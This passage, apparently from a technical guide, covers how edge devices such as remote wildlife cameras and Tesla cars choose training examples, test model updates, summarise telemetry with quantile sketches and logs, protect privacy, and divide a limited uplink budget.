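Dong and colleagues tested this on 22 YouTube videos of about 20 minutes each, filmed during the day and at night, in sun, rain and snow. Seven simulated cameras shared one server. One baseline never updated its model, and another updated it once, using the first 100 seconds of each video. AMS retrains repeatedly for a fixed number of rounds, and Ekya retrains once every 200 seconds after searching for good training settings.

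| Method | Agreement with remote model | Time per update | Upload (kbit/s) | Download (kbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 62.4% | – | 0 | 0 |
| One update | 64.0% | – | 42 | 11 |
| AMS | 68.9% | 114 s | 255 | 353 |
| Ekya | 68.7% | 103 s | 255 | 358 |
| EdgeSync | 72.1% | 21 s | 178 | 1,836 |

The paper calls the first column accuracy, but it measures agreement with the larger model, whose labels nobody checked. Without the filter, EdgeSync scored 71.1%, so the filter accounts for only one percentage point of a lead of about three. The paper reports no comparison with sending a random 70% of frames, so even that point might come from sending fewer frames rather than better ones. EdgeSync uploads less than AMS, but its frequent model updates bring its total traffic to more than three times that of AMS.

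In a separate test with an update every 100 seconds, sending about 30% of the frames seems to have worked as well as sending them all, while 20% was too few. The example camera can send only 2% of its frames, and if it chooses them by the two scores alone, they could all show the same branch.

### Choosing among flagged mistakes

Kang and colleagues choose training examples from the cases that model assertions flag, which can include mistakes the model made with high confidence. Their selection algorithm, BAL, works in rounds. In the first round, it picks flagged cases at random from each assertion, people label them and an engineer retrains the model. BAL then measures how much the number of cases flagged by each assertion has fallen. The larger the fall, the more examples BAL picks from that assertion in the next round, on the assumption that its earlier examples helped improve the model.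 Within each assertion, BAL favours cases with high severity scores.

For example, suppose 100 examples can be labelled, and retraining has cut the flicker check's flags by 20% and the appear check's by 5%. BAL divides 75 of the labels in proportion to those reductions, giving about 60 to flicker and 15 to appear. It uses the other 25 for exploration, choosing at random and treating both assertions equally, so that one poor round doesn't rule out the appear check. If every assertion's flags fall by less than 1%, BAL goes back to random or uncertainty sampling.

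The main test used a night-time street video, with 300,000 frames to choose from and 100 labels in each of five rounds. Kang and colleagues measured *mean average precision*, a standard score for object detectors that drops when they miss objects or draw false boxes. BAL reached 62% with 40% fewer labels than random or uncertainty sampling needed. Since labels were added 100 at a time, that probably means 300 labels instead of 500.

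After five rounds, BAL led both methods by 1.5 percentage points. Each trial ran only twice, so chance could account for some of this lead. BAL also beat both methods on driving data. In a heartbeat test with one assertion and eight runs, choosing flagged examples beat random sampling but only matched uncertainty sampling.

The comparison also included picking flagged examples at random, and BAL was ahead of this method by the last round. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the assertions themselves. The comparison did not include a method based on difference, such as Sener and Savarese's 2017 core-set approach, which is designed so that every unlabelled example has a similar labelled one.

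EdgeSync, which came five years later, needs no handwritten rules and updates a model within seconds, but its entropy score misses confident mistakes. BAL can find those mistakes only if someone has written a suitable rule, and it needs people to label them. The two papers used different videos and measures, so their gains are not comparable.

BAL also rewards a fall in flags even when errors have not fallen. If retraining made the example camera report a moving shadow in every picture instead of every other one, the flicker flags would disappear and BAL would select more cases like this one for labelling.

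### Asking a fleet for one kind of scene

An operator who already knows which situations the model handles poorly can have the devices look for them. Tesla's European patent *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), filed in 2019, describes how cars could do this.

To collect pictures of tyres lying in the road, for example, engineers start with perhaps 100 to 1,000 labelled examples. They run these through a copy of the network that the cars already use and take the output of one of its middle layers, which might be 1,024 numbers. They then train a *trigger*, a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the picture probably shows a tyre. The car's network already computes the 1,024 numbers for its normal work, so the trigger adds very little computing.

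A trigger of this size would also suit a remote wildlife camera. At four bytes per weight, it takes up 4 KB, which even a 2.4-kilobit-per-second satellite link could deliver in about 14 seconds.

Extra conditions prevent duplicates. A car might send at most one picture every 30 minutes, or only the highest-scoring one from the same place in the past ten minutes. The patent also covers tyres that the trigger misses. If several cars report something at one spot, the server can request pictures from others nearby, whatever their trigger scores. Some of those pictures will show the tyre from an angle missing from the first few hundred examples.

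Most of the examples a trigger collects may still be false positives. If one in 10,000 of the example camera's pictures shows a porcupine, it takes about 30 such pictures a month. A trigger that selects 90% of them and 0.1% of the others would send 27 pictures of porcupines and 300 other pictures. Sorting through these 327 pictures is worthwhile, since a random 327 would almost certainly contain no porcupines. Karpathy describes a similar step, in which a person or a more accurate model checks each upload before anyone trains on it.

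A patent doesn't prove that anyone uses the method it describes, but there is some second-hand evidence that Tesla uses this one. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a summary of a talk by Karpathy, reports that Tesla's model had trouble with stop signs partly hidden by leaves. The boxes around the signs flickered, which helped engineers notice the problem. They sent a detector for such signs to the cars and received tens of thousands of new examples.

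The newsletter Dynamically Typed, summarising a talk he gave in 2021, reports that 221 triggers were then in use. These figures come from the company, and neither summary reports an independent check. An outsider did at least confirm that the cars send data. According to CleanTechnica's *New Tesla Autopilot Software Update Increases Shadow Mode Data Collection* (2017), Tesla said it had begun to collect short video clips after an owner gained access to his car's data stream.

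### Running a new model in silence

A device can also run a candidate model beside the active one and record the candidate's answers without acting on them. Tesla calls this *shadow mode*. In a letter to California's motor vehicle department, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company says that features run in the background in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars "without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla then compares them with its existing driver assistance and with what drivers do. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Director Makes Several Interesting Comments* (2016), the head of Autopilot describes installing "inert" features to see how they perform over tens of millions of miles, though these are also the company's own claims.

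Silent running suits a limited connection because only the disagreements need checking. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those pictures don't affect the difference in their error counts. The example camera has two labels, so exactly one model is right in each disagreement. Suppose the models disagree on 120 of a day's 10,000 pictures, and the camera uploads all 120. If a person finds that the candidate is right in 80 and the active model in 40, the candidate made 40 fewer errors that day, and nobody had to label the other 9,880 pictures. The 95% interval for this advantage is about 20 to 60 errors a day, but it would be wider if many of the disagreements came from the same scene.

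Disagreements between the models are also often good training examples, since at least one model got each of them wrong. But they will not include the leopard if both models label it "empty".

Running two models takes more memory and energy than running one, and a small chip may not have room for both. In that case, the operator could instead run the candidate model on pictures from the memory card.

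For cars, the comparison with drivers is harder to interpret. A driver who brakes may have seen a hazard or missed a turning, so the driver's action is not ground truth. A silent model also never affects traffic, so the test can't show how other drivers would respond to it.

### Who supplies the labels

People usually give the most trustworthy labels, but they are slow. *Continual Learning at the Edge* (García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a Spanish cheese factory in which a person labels new samples whenever the model needs retraining. The system runs on a Raspberry Pi and predicts whether a batch will have the wrong hardness, which the factory otherwise learns from laboratory tests after production. The researchers tested it only in simulation, using the factory's data. After training on 317 samples, it raised an alarm for 17 of 24 defective production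 runs and 4 of 26 good ones.

Rules can supply some labels without human work. Kang and colleagues retrained the street-video detector on 1,000 extra frames, 750 of them flagged by the flicker check, and used their software to fill in the missing boxes. The detector's score rose from 34.4% to 49.9% with no new human labels. The same approach raised heartbeat accuracy only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

A larger remote model is the cheapest source of labels for big collections, but a local model trained on those labels also learns the remote model's mistakes. For example, given 50 pictures of animals in deep shade, the remote model might find 10 of the animals, while the local model finds those 10 and another 10. If the operator trains the local model on the remote model's labels, it learns to call the extra 10 pictures "empty". Its agreement with the remote model on these pictures rises from 80% to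 100%, which EdgeSync's measure would record as an improvement, but its recall falls from 40% to 20%.

Scattered labelling errors do less damage than consistent ones, because they vary and training partly averages them out. The model being trained can learn a consistent error as if it were a real pattern. The operator should therefore have a person check some of the remote model's labels, including a random sample and cases where the remote model overruled a confident local answer.

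It also helps if the labeller has information the device lacked. According to Dynamically Typed, Tesla combines human annotators with radar and neural networks too slow to run in a car. Someone labelling the leopard could look at the next few pictures, in which it might walk into the light.

### How hard cases can spoil easy ones

A model that trains mostly on difficult pictures can become worse at ordinary ones. One reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new examples changes parameters that the network needed for old ones. Hao and colleagues' fog model, for instance, was right far less often on clear pictures than on foggy ones.

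García-Santaclara and colleagues address forgetting with a second model that generates artificial examples of earlier tasks. The classifier is trained on these alongside the new data, so the device doesn't have to store old samples. They report no test without this step, so their results don't show how much forgetting it prevented. Mixing real ordinary pictures into the training set is simpler if the operator has kept some. Karpathy's patent similarly describes adding the new examples to an existing, more general set.

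A second reason is that hard examples give the model a false idea of how common animals are. About 3.4% of the example camera's pictures contain an animal. If half of the new training pictures do, a model that learns this proportion will multiply the odds of "animal" by

(0.5 / 0.5) / (337 / 9,663) ≈ 28.7

A picture with a 5% true probability of containing an animal has odds of 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 28.7 gives 1.51, or a probability of 60%. The camera would report an animal, although 19 out of 20 such pictures are empty. An engineer can divide the odds by 28.7 after training, or give ordinary pictures more weight during training. Both corrections require knowing how the device chose its examples.

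### What an update should pass before release

The main protection is a test set that nobody uses for training. It needs a random sample as well as hard cases, all labelled by people. It should also come from different days from the training pictures, because two pictures taken nine seconds apart are almost identical, and a model could do well on the second by memorising the first. Kang and colleagues tested their street-video detector on 25,000 frames from a different day.

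Here is an invented set of results for the example camera, where the first two rows come from one fully labelled day.

| Test | Active model | Candidate | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals found | 240 of 337 | 250 of 337 | At least 240 | Pass |
| False alarms | 60 | 85 | At most 66 | Fail |
| Animals found in shade or fog | 30 of 100 | 55 of 100 | At least 45 | Pass |
| Old mistakes that stay fixed | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 40 of 40 | Fail |

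The candidate is much better at the hard cases, but on the ordinary day its errors rise from 157 to 172. It may still be the better model, because if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the day's weighted error total falls from 1,030 to 955. The operator should decide how to weigh misses against false alarms and set the requirements accordingly before seeing the results, and could try a higher reporting threshold before rejecting the candidate.

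The last row contains mistakes that earlier updates corrected. Tesla builds a similar collection by turning wrong predictions into new tests, according to Dynamically Typed. NVIDIA, which supplies Tesla with chips, says Tesla runs a network through about a million recorded clips until it makes no mistakes, then sends the network back to the cars. If the network was trained on those clips, a perfect score is weak evidence, because it may have memorised them.

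Engineers should test the exact version they intend to install, on the same kind of chip, since quantisation can reduce accuracy for some classes. They can then run it without acting on its outputs, or install it on a few devices first, such as 20 cameras out of 1,000, and keep the old version on each device in case they need to restore it. The cheese factory's system switches to the new model once retraining finishes, and García-Santaclara and colleagues describe no minimum score that the new model must reach first.

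Each EdgeSync update takes 21 seconds, so a person couldn't approve every one, but a program could test each new model on a few hundred human-labelled pictures and block the release if the score fell too far. The test needs human labels because a local model that had copied the remote model's mistakes would pass a test based on the remote model's labels. Karpathy notes that changing the main network may also break the triggers that collect the next set of examples, because they depend on the numbers the network's middle layers produce. Engineers may therefore have to retrain the porcupine trigger before the updated cameras can use it.

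## What can a device send instead of raw data?

The example camera can send only 200 of the day's 10,000 pictures, but it can send a few numbers about all of them. At 100 KB per compressed picture, the day's pictures total 1 GB, and the connection can carry only 20 MB a day. The table shows how much of the 20 MB each kind of message would use, based on invented but realistic sizes.

| What the camera sends | Size of each | Total per day | Share of 20 MB |
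|---|---|---|---|
| A sign of life every hour | 12 bytes | 288 bytes | under 0.01% |
| Four daily counts | 4 bytes | 16 bytes | under 0.01% |
| Two confidence histograms | 80 bytes | 160 bytes | under 0.01% |
| One quantile sketch | 440 bytes | 440 bytes | under 0.01% |
| A log entry for every decision | 16 bytes | 160 KB | 0.8% |
| A feature vector for every picture | 1 KB | 10 MB | 50% |
| A crop from each of 300 reports | 10 KB | 3 MB | 15% |
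| A thumbnail of every picture | 5 KB | 50 MB | 250% |
| Clips of nine events, 21 pictures each | 2.1 MB | 19 MB | 95% |
| Every picture | 100 KB | 1 GB | 5,000% |

The first five together take less than 1% of the connection, so this camera could send all of them every day.

### The smallest messages

A sign of life contains little more than the device's number, the time and the battery level. In the Gabon elephant trial, an hourly message would have revealed within an hour or two the flat battery that caused 154 lost alerts. But a sign of life shows only that the computer and the link work, so a camera that an elephant has turned to face the ground would keep sending them as normal.

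Daily counts would probably reveal that camera's fault, because its reports would fall from about 300 to almost none. But the counts don't distinguish animals from false alarms, so a rise in false alarms can hide a fall in correct reports. If the camera's correct reports fell from 240 to 200 while its false alarms rose from 60 to 100, the total would still be 300, although precision would have dropped from 80% to 67% and recall from 71% to 59%.

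A confidence histogram counts how many decisions fall into each range of confidence. With two labels, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so 20 bins are each 2.5 percentage points wide. The example camera keeps one histogram for "animal" and one for "empty". With 4-byte counters, the two histograms take 2 × 20 × 4 = 160 bytes. The operator can compare them with those from a normal week using the change tests described earlier.

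A histogram of confidence scores may show that something changed, but it cannot show whether a particular image contained an animal. The leopard image that the model labelled "empty" with 99.9% confidence adds one to the top bin, and so does an image of only a shadow with the same score.

Equal bins also hide changes among the most confident answers. The camera's 9,500 high-confidence decisions have an average confidence of 99.9%, so nearly all of them are in the top bin, which starts at 97.5%. If fog lowered the confidence of each to about 98.5%, the histogram would hardly change, even though the model's *doubt* (100% minus its confidence) would have risen from 0.1% to 1.5%.

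### How a quantile sketch works

A *quantile sketch* is a small summary from which an operator can estimate any percentile of a large set of numbers. *DDSketch* (Masson, Rim and Lee, 2019) describes one built at the monitoring company Datadog. Its buckets widen in proportion to the values, so it can separate a doubt of 0.1% from one of 0.2% and still cover doubts up to 50%.

The engineer first chooses a relative accuracy α, which determines how much wider each bucket is than the one before:

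γ = (1 + α) / (1 − α)

The device assigns each value *x* to the bucket numbered log *x* / log γ, rounded up, and adds one to that bucket's counter. Setting α to one third is far too coarse for real use, but it makes the example easy to follow. γ is then 2, so each bucket is twice as wide as the last. The example uses 100 pictures from a camera in clear weather and 100 from a camera in fog.

| Doubt | Clear camera | Foggy camera | Together |
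|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2% | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| 0.2–0.4% | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 0.4–0.8% | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.8–1.6% | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| 1.6–3.2% | 1 | 40 | 41 |

To merge the two sketches, the server adds the counters in each row. To find the 90th percentile of doubt across all 200 pictures, it counts upwards from the smallest value until it reaches the 180th picture, which is in the last bucket. It then reports 2/(γ + 1) times the bucket's upper limit, or 2.13%. The true value is between 1.6% and 3.2%, so the answer is off by at most a third of the true value.

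The merged sketch is exactly what one device would have produced from all 200 pictures. If each camera had sent only its 90th percentile, the server would have received 0.53% and 2.13%. Their average is 1.33%, which is outside the correct bucket. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics Data Model*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, advises against precalculated percentiles in new applications for this reason. Histograms are also hard to merge if each device sets its own bin limits to suit its data, because the bins don't match.

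A sketch accurate to within 5% needs about 110 buckets, or 440 bytes, to cover doubts from 0.001% to 50%. For accuracy to within 1%, it needs about 540 buckets, or 2.2 KB. The default in OpenTelemetry's *Exponential Histograms* is 160 buckets, which can cover values that differ by up to a factor of a million with an error of about 4.3%.

If a sketch runs out of buckets, DDSketch combines the two with the smallest values. The smallest values rarely matter for web delays, but here they are the model's most confident answers, so an engineer should combine buckets at the other end. *UDDSketch* (Epicoco, Melle and colleagues, 2020) instead combines every neighbouring pair of buckets. This doubles the guaranteed error limit, for example from 1% to 2%, but the limit still applies to every percentile.

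A finer sketch can't recover detail that the model has already lost to rounding. If the chip stores its final probabilities as 8-bit numbers, the possible values are about 0.4 percentage points apart, so confidences of 99.9% and 99.95% may be stored as the same value.

Other sketches keep a selection of the actual values. When KLL, a widely studied design, fills part of its memory, it sorts the values there, keeps every second one and counts it twice. Its error limit applies to a value's rank, so the value itself can still be far off. In a set of two million web requests, Masson and colleagues found that a rank error of half a percentage point could put the estimated 99th percentile anywhere from 2 to 20 seconds.

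A fleet may merge its sketches in several steps, such as from camera to valley to park. Domes and Veselý (2026), in *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability*, explain that a *fully mergeable* sketch keeps its error limit in whatever order it is merged. The popular t-digest can be merged and is usually accurate, but some data can make its error almost arbitrarily large. In early experiments, their own sketch had about half the error of ReqSketch, a leading alternative, after merging, but they have yet to tune it for practical use.

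### A record of every decision

A sketch has no record of when anything happened. The phones in the system that Hao and colleagues built send a log entry for each decision, and the example camera could do the same in 16 bytes:

- time (4 bytes) and picture number (4)
- label and warning flags (1)
- confidence (2)
- brightness, temperature and battery level (3)
- probability of selection for upload (2)

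A day of entries would take about nine minutes on a 2.4-kilobit satellite link.

The operator could use the log to spot the rock that looks like an animal in low sun, because it would show 40 reports in a row at nearly the same time every afternoon, which few animals would produce. The operator could also calculate how many reports a different threshold would have given, or run a flicker check on the server. The missed leopard would still be hard to find, because the log would record it as one confident "empty" among thousands.

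Some facts apply to the whole day, so the camera can send them once, then again whenever they change. Without them, the numbers it sends can have several explanations.

| What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model and firmware version | A faulty update looks like a change in the weather |
| Reporting threshold | A higher threshold looks like a fall in animal numbers |
| Sensor state, such as exposure and infrared lamp | A broken lamp looks like a dark night |
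| Start and end time | 300 reports could cover a day or six hours |
| Number of dropped records | Lost data look like a quiet period |
| Probability of selection | Nobody can weight the errors found in an audit |

Lost log entries, like lost audit pictures, can bias the results if most of them come from bad weather. Numbering the pictures helps detect these losses, since a jump from 4,210 to 4,380 means that 169 entries are missing, even if the device failed to count them.

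Running totals survive lost messages better than daily counts. Suppose a camera's total number of reports is 300 after one day, 610 after two and 890 after three. If the second message is lost, the operator still knows there were 590 reports over the last two days. But if the camera restarts and its next total is 40, the operator has to know when the count began. OpenTelemetry therefore strongly recommends sending a start time with every total. It also lets a device mark a restart at an unknown time, so the receiver can tell that earlier data may be missing.

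### Features, thumbnails and crops

A feature vector is a list of numbers from inside the network, usually from one of its last layers. A short version could fit in a log. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor that reduces each run of a model to eight numbers: two for the input, three for the layers inside and three for the output. The circuits add up values, count zeros and track the maximum as the data pass through, so they never store the full data. At two bytes per number, adding them would double the size of the example camera's log. They could reveal a black frame or a layer with abnormally high values, but they can't identify what was in the picture.

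The operator can do much more with a vector of 1,024 one-byte numbers. A server could group similar pictures, pick out unusual ones or run a new trigger for porcupines on last month's data. However, the leopard's vector would probably still resemble a shadow's. Vectors from different model versions also can't be compared, so a model update could make a year's collection useless for spotting change.

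A person needs a picture to check whether an animal was there. A 5 KB thumbnail is enough to show an elephant in the open, and the daily allowance would cover 4,000 such thumbnails. A small or half-hidden animal may disappear when the camera shrinks the picture, so a thumbnail that looks empty is weak evidence that the device was right to report "empty". A crop keeps the full detail of one region, so it is better for telling an impala from a duiker. A person can use it to confirm or correct a reported animal, but the device can't crop an animal it missed because it has no box to mark the region.

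### Clips that begin before the event

The most useful picture may already be gone by the time a model reports an animal. A *ring buffer* prevents this by keeping recent pictures in a fixed block of memory and overwriting the oldest with each new one. In a buffer with 20 places, picture 47 replaces picture 27. When something triggers a clip, the device copies the last ten pictures and adds the next ten. For the example camera, that covers 90 seconds on either side of the trigger.

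The buffer has to be long enough for late triggers. If a remote model's reply arrives five minutes after a picture was taken, the camera will have taken 33 more. The buffer must therefore hold at least 44 pictures to still include the original and the ten before it.

Pictures from before the trigger can reveal missed detections. If an antelope walks into view and the model recognises it only in the third picture, the clip contains two misses that a person can label with confidence. These pictures are good training examples, but they can't be used to measure recall, because an animal that the model misses in every picture never triggers a clip.

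The cause of an accident often occurs in the seconds before the trigger. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the American road-safety regulator, extends the pre-crash record in cars from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten, which gives 200 readings of each quantity instead of 10. A car at 20 metres a second travels 100 metres in 5 seconds, so the shorter record might begin with the braking and leave out what led to it.

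The 2024 rule set a deadline of September 2027 for introducing the longer record, but NHTSA (2026) changed it after petitions from the car industry. According to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a summary of the amended rule, the requirement now applies to 25% of the vehicles concerned from September 2028, rising to all of them in September 2031.

*Retractor DB* (Widera, 2026) suggests that vibration or electrical sensors send a small share of their readings all the time and fill in the rest around events. A device might normally send every tenth reading. After a trigger, it would send the other nine tenths for the chosen period, and the server would merge the two without gaps or duplicates. Widera proves that the merge is exact even when the two rates do not divide evenly. Each clip also carries a description of its format and an index of missing readings. Widera presents this as an illustration and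 has not yet tested the whole process.

A fast vibration may be missing from the sparse readings a device sends between events, or it may look like a slow one. If the trigger also misses the vibration, the server never receives the detail.

### Choosing what to leave out

European data protection law requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose, a principle known as *data minimisation*. For the example camera, this might mean sending counts of people instead of pictures, or deleting pictures of people before any upload.

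A small message can be more sensitive than a large one. A 16-byte entry with a rhinoceros label, a time and a camera number could help a poacher more than a blurred photograph with no location. The entry "human, 02:14" may identify someone if only one household uses the path. The operator should consider each field separately, and could send only the hour of a detection or delay sensitive entries for a week.

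Leaving fields out makes faults harder to trace. Hao and colleagues recommend an exhaustive list of attributes to help find unexpected causes. But a phone's model, language, location and usual hours may together identify its owner. One compromise is to keep the full log on the device for a limited time and request extra fields only to explain an alarm, subject to any legal duty to keep records.

An attacker may be able to turn feature vectors back into pictures. Someone with a copy of the network, perhaps from a stolen camera, can run their own photographs through it and record the vectors. They can then train a second network to reconstruct each photograph from its vector, and use it on intercepted vectors. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) applied this approach to a standard image classifier and recovered colours and rough outlines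 from its last layers, and even from its class probabilities.

A vector's small size offers little protection, because a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels also takes 1,024 bytes and can show that a person was there and roughly what they were doing. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the vectors in transit, but the operator's server can still read them. If the purpose is only to find unusual pictures, the device can calculate each picture's distance to the nearest training example and send only that number.

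### Adding up reports without reading them

An operator who needs only a fleet's total doesn't have to see each device's contribution. In *secure aggregation*, which Bonawitz and colleagues developed for phones in 2017, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number. One device adds the number to its count, and the other subtracts it from its own.

Suppose cameras A, B and C have 5, 9 and 4 drift warnings. A and B share the secret number 17, A and C share 40, and B and C share 25.

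- A sends 5 + 17 + 40 = 62
- B sends 9 − 17 + 25 = 17
- C sends 4 − 40 − 25 = −61

The total of 18 is correct, although none of the three messages reveals a camera's own count. Real systems use much larger random numbers.

DDSketch suits this method because merging it only requires adding counters. The devices have to agree on the buckets in advance and send the empty ones too. KLL does not suit it because merging it requires sorting the actual values.

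The method is harder to use on unreliable links. If camera C loses its connection after the three cameras have agreed on their numbers, 40 and 25 no longer cancel, and the remaining cameras have to help the server remove them. The operator also can't tell from the total that one camera has mud on its lens. If the operator gets a total for 1,000 devices and another for 999 of them, they can subtract one from the other to find the excluded device's count.

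### Randomised response and rare faults

*Randomised response* protects each answer by randomly making some answers false. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. A drift report from a phone can be sensitive too, since it may reveal that the owner has travelled somewhere unusual.

Suppose 1,000 phones each have a true yes-or-no drift report, and each flips its answer with probability 0.25. The expected share of "yes" answers is

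0.75 × true share + 0.25 × (1 − true share) = 0.25 + 0.5 × true share

If 300 of 1,000 phones send "yes", the estimated share that have drifted is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 10%. A "yes" from any one phone proves little, because when 10% of phones have drifted, three out of four "yes" answers are false. Either answer changes the odds that a phone has drifted by at most a factor of three.

The random flips make the total less precise. The number of "yes" answers varies by about 14 from chance alone, and dividing by 0.5 doubles this to about 27 phones. The 95% interval for the true share is therefore about 4.6% to 15.4%. Without the flips, the operator would know the number of drift reports exactly.

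A rare fault can go undetected. If ten of the 1,000 phones have it, the expected number of "yes" answers rises from 250 to 255. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need at least 273 "yes" answers to signal a fault, so it would detect this one only about 10% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the fault would have to affect about 68 of the 1,000 phones, or the fleet would need about 46,000 phones with the same 1% fault rate.

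Polling the same phones every day improves the estimate but weakens their privacy. After 46 days with fresh coin flips each day, a phone with a lasting fault would have sent "yes" about 35 times and a healthy one about 12 times, so the operator could easily tell them apart. The phone can prevent this by repeating its first randomised answer for as long as its true answer stays the same, but then the extra days add no precision.

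Apple's *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a similar system, in which phones give noisy answers about whether their owners have used particular phrases to create custom emoji. Apple says this reveals popular requests and guarantees that rare ones stay hidden. That protects users, but the same guarantee would make it hard for an operator to find a fault in only ten phones.

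Secure aggregation allows much less noise, because the devices or a trusted server can add it once to the total. With the same factor-of-three limit for each phone, the noise in the total would typically be 1.3 phones instead of 27. An operator could then easily detect ten faulty phones, but not identify them. A wildlife operator will usually want reports that name the camera, because a ranger has to know which one has a muddy lens. It can protect privacy better by keeping pictures of people off the network.

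## How should a limited connection be divided among the different kinds of data?

The example camera can send 20 MB a day, shared among urgent alerts, pictures for the remote model, audit samples, training examples and summaries. An operator can sensibly rank most messages by expected benefit per byte and send them in that order until the allowance runs out. But this ranking would never select a picture of an ordinary "empty" scene, and the operator needs many of those to measure how many animals the camera misses.

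### Value per byte

The ranking is simple to calculate:

value per byte = expected benefit / size

A message's benefit here is the number of errors it corrects or avoids. The camera gets 20% of its low-confidence pictures wrong, so sending one to a perfect remote model corrects 0.2 errors on average. At 100 KB a picture, that is 2 errors per megabyte. A 10 KB crop of the same doubtful animal would correct ten times as many errors per byte, provided the remote model could still recognise the animal. A 50-byte alert reports a real animal 80% of the time, so a megabyte of alerts reports 16,000 real animals. The alerts should go first, even if these figures are wrong by a factor of a hundred.

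A random picture that the camera labelled "empty" has a 1% chance of showing a missed animal, so it is worth 0.1 per megabyte. The 500 low-confidence pictures each day are each worth 20 times as much, so they would take all 200 places.

The calculation undervalues audit pictures because it values each one separately. The operator learns almost nothing from one more empty scene, but can estimate the miss rate for all the pictures the camera labels empty by checking 900 audit pictures over a month. If that estimate leads the operator to find and repair a fault that has doubled the misses, the camera will miss 97 fewer animals a day, whereas offloading 100 pictures a day corrects about 20 errors.

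Since nobody can reliably estimate the value of a single audit picture, the usual solution is to reserve a share of the connection for audit pictures before ranking anything else. That share has to stay reserved on busy days too, because if urgent pictures displaced audit pictures whenever it was foggy, the sample would contain the fewest pictures from the conditions that cause the most errors.

### One day's budget

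One way to divide the example camera's 20 MB is to compress each picture to 99 KB instead of 100 KB, which makes room for the alerts and summaries.

| What the camera sends | Number | Size | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 300 | 0.02 MB | Immediate reports |
| Summaries and decision log | – | 0.16 MB | Signs of faults and drift |
| Low-confidence pictures to offload | 100 | 9.9 MB | About 20 errors corrected |
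| Audit pictures from animal reports | 30 | 3.0 MB | Precision, to within 2.6 points after 30 days |
| Audit pictures from "empty" decisions | 30 | 3.0 MB | Miss rate, to within 0.65 points after 30 days |
| Training examples | 40 | 4.0 MB | 1,200 new examples a month |

The 0.65 comes from the same formula as the earlier audit. Thirty pictures a day for 30 days make 900 checks, which will include about nine missed animals:

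1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 900) = 0.65 percentage points

The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.35% to 1.65%, and the camera's recall from 60% to 88%. The formula is rough with only nine misses, and an exact calculation gives a miss rate of about 0.5% to 1.9%.

An operator with a long record of misses would probably notice if the miss rate doubled. Suppose the operator knows from that record that nine misses a month is normal, and investigates whenever there are 15 or more. An ordinary month would trigger an investigation about 4% of the time, and a month with a doubled miss rate 79% of the time. If the operator had only one earlier month for comparison, the chance of recognising the change would fall below half, because the earlier count would be as uncertain as the new one.

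A migration could also double the miss rate without any change in the model, but the number of reports would then nearly double too, so the operator should check both figures.

The next table shows what happens if the operator moves pictures between offloading and the "empty" audit and leaves the rest of the budget unchanged. The alarm threshold in each row keeps false alarms below 5%.

| "Empty" pictures audited per day | Margin after 30 days | Chance of noticing a doubling | Pictures offloaded per day | Errors corrected per day |
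|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | None | 130 | 26 |
| 10 | 1.13 points | 39% | 120 | 24 |
| 30 | 0.65 points | 79% | 100 | 20 |
| 60 | 0.46 points | 97% | 70 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.36 points | over 99% | 30 | 6 |

Sending 30 audit pictures instead of 10 doubles the chance of noticing the fault but means four fewer corrections a day. Sending 100 instead of 60 means eight fewer corrections and barely raises that chance. Between 30 and 60 looks reasonable, with 60 for a new camera whose usual miss rate nobody knows yet.

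A camera model that drew boxes around animals could ease the trade-off. The operator could then check the 30 reports from 10 KB crops, which together take the space of three pictures. The other 27 places could go to the "empty" audit, nearly doubling it without reducing anything else.

### When energy is scarcer than bytes

On a solar-powered device, the energy needed to send a message depends less on its size than on whether the radio is already awake. Fang and colleagues found that waking the satellite terminals at their salmon rivers takes 9.26 kilojoules each time, however much data follows. At the median upload speed of 10.8 megabits a second, sending the example camera's whole 20 MB would take about 15 seconds and use roughly 1 kilojoule, a ninth of the energy needed to wake the terminal.

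It makes sense to collect messages and send them together, because once the terminal is awake, sending another picture uses very little extra energy. Waking the terminal every hour would use about 62 watt-hours a day, but the panels at one site produced only 21 on the worst days. Urgent alerts can't wait for the next batch, so a separate low-power radio for text messages may be worth its price.

Even in sleep mode, the terminal draws 26.3 watts, which would use up the worst day's 21 watt-hours in 48 minutes. An operator might do better to cut its power completely between uploads, although a cold start could well take longer than three minutes.

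### What to do when the link fails

Connections fail for days at a time. In an early trial at one river, bad weather drained the battery five times, with a median downtime of 120 hours, and somebody had to restart the system by hand each time. A device that loses only its connection can keep recording, so it needs rules for what to send first when the connection returns and what to delete if its storage fills up.

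The right order for uploading data depends on its purpose. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lets operators of its industrial edge software store up to 30 days of data during an outage and choose the order of upload afterwards. According to its announcement, readings beyond a certain age may be useless for immediate action but can be important for diagnosing long-term trends (AWS, 2022).

For the example camera, these rules would be a reasonable start:

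| Data | Order after an outage | If storage runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the outage | First | Keep |
| Alerts under an hour old | Second, newest first | Keep |
| Older alerts, summaries and log | Third | Keep, because they are tiny |
| Audit pictures | In their reserved share, oldest first | Delete some at random and record how many |
| Pictures waiting for the remote model | Cancel the request after a few hours | Treat as training candidates |
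| Training examples | Last | Delete the lowest-ranked first |

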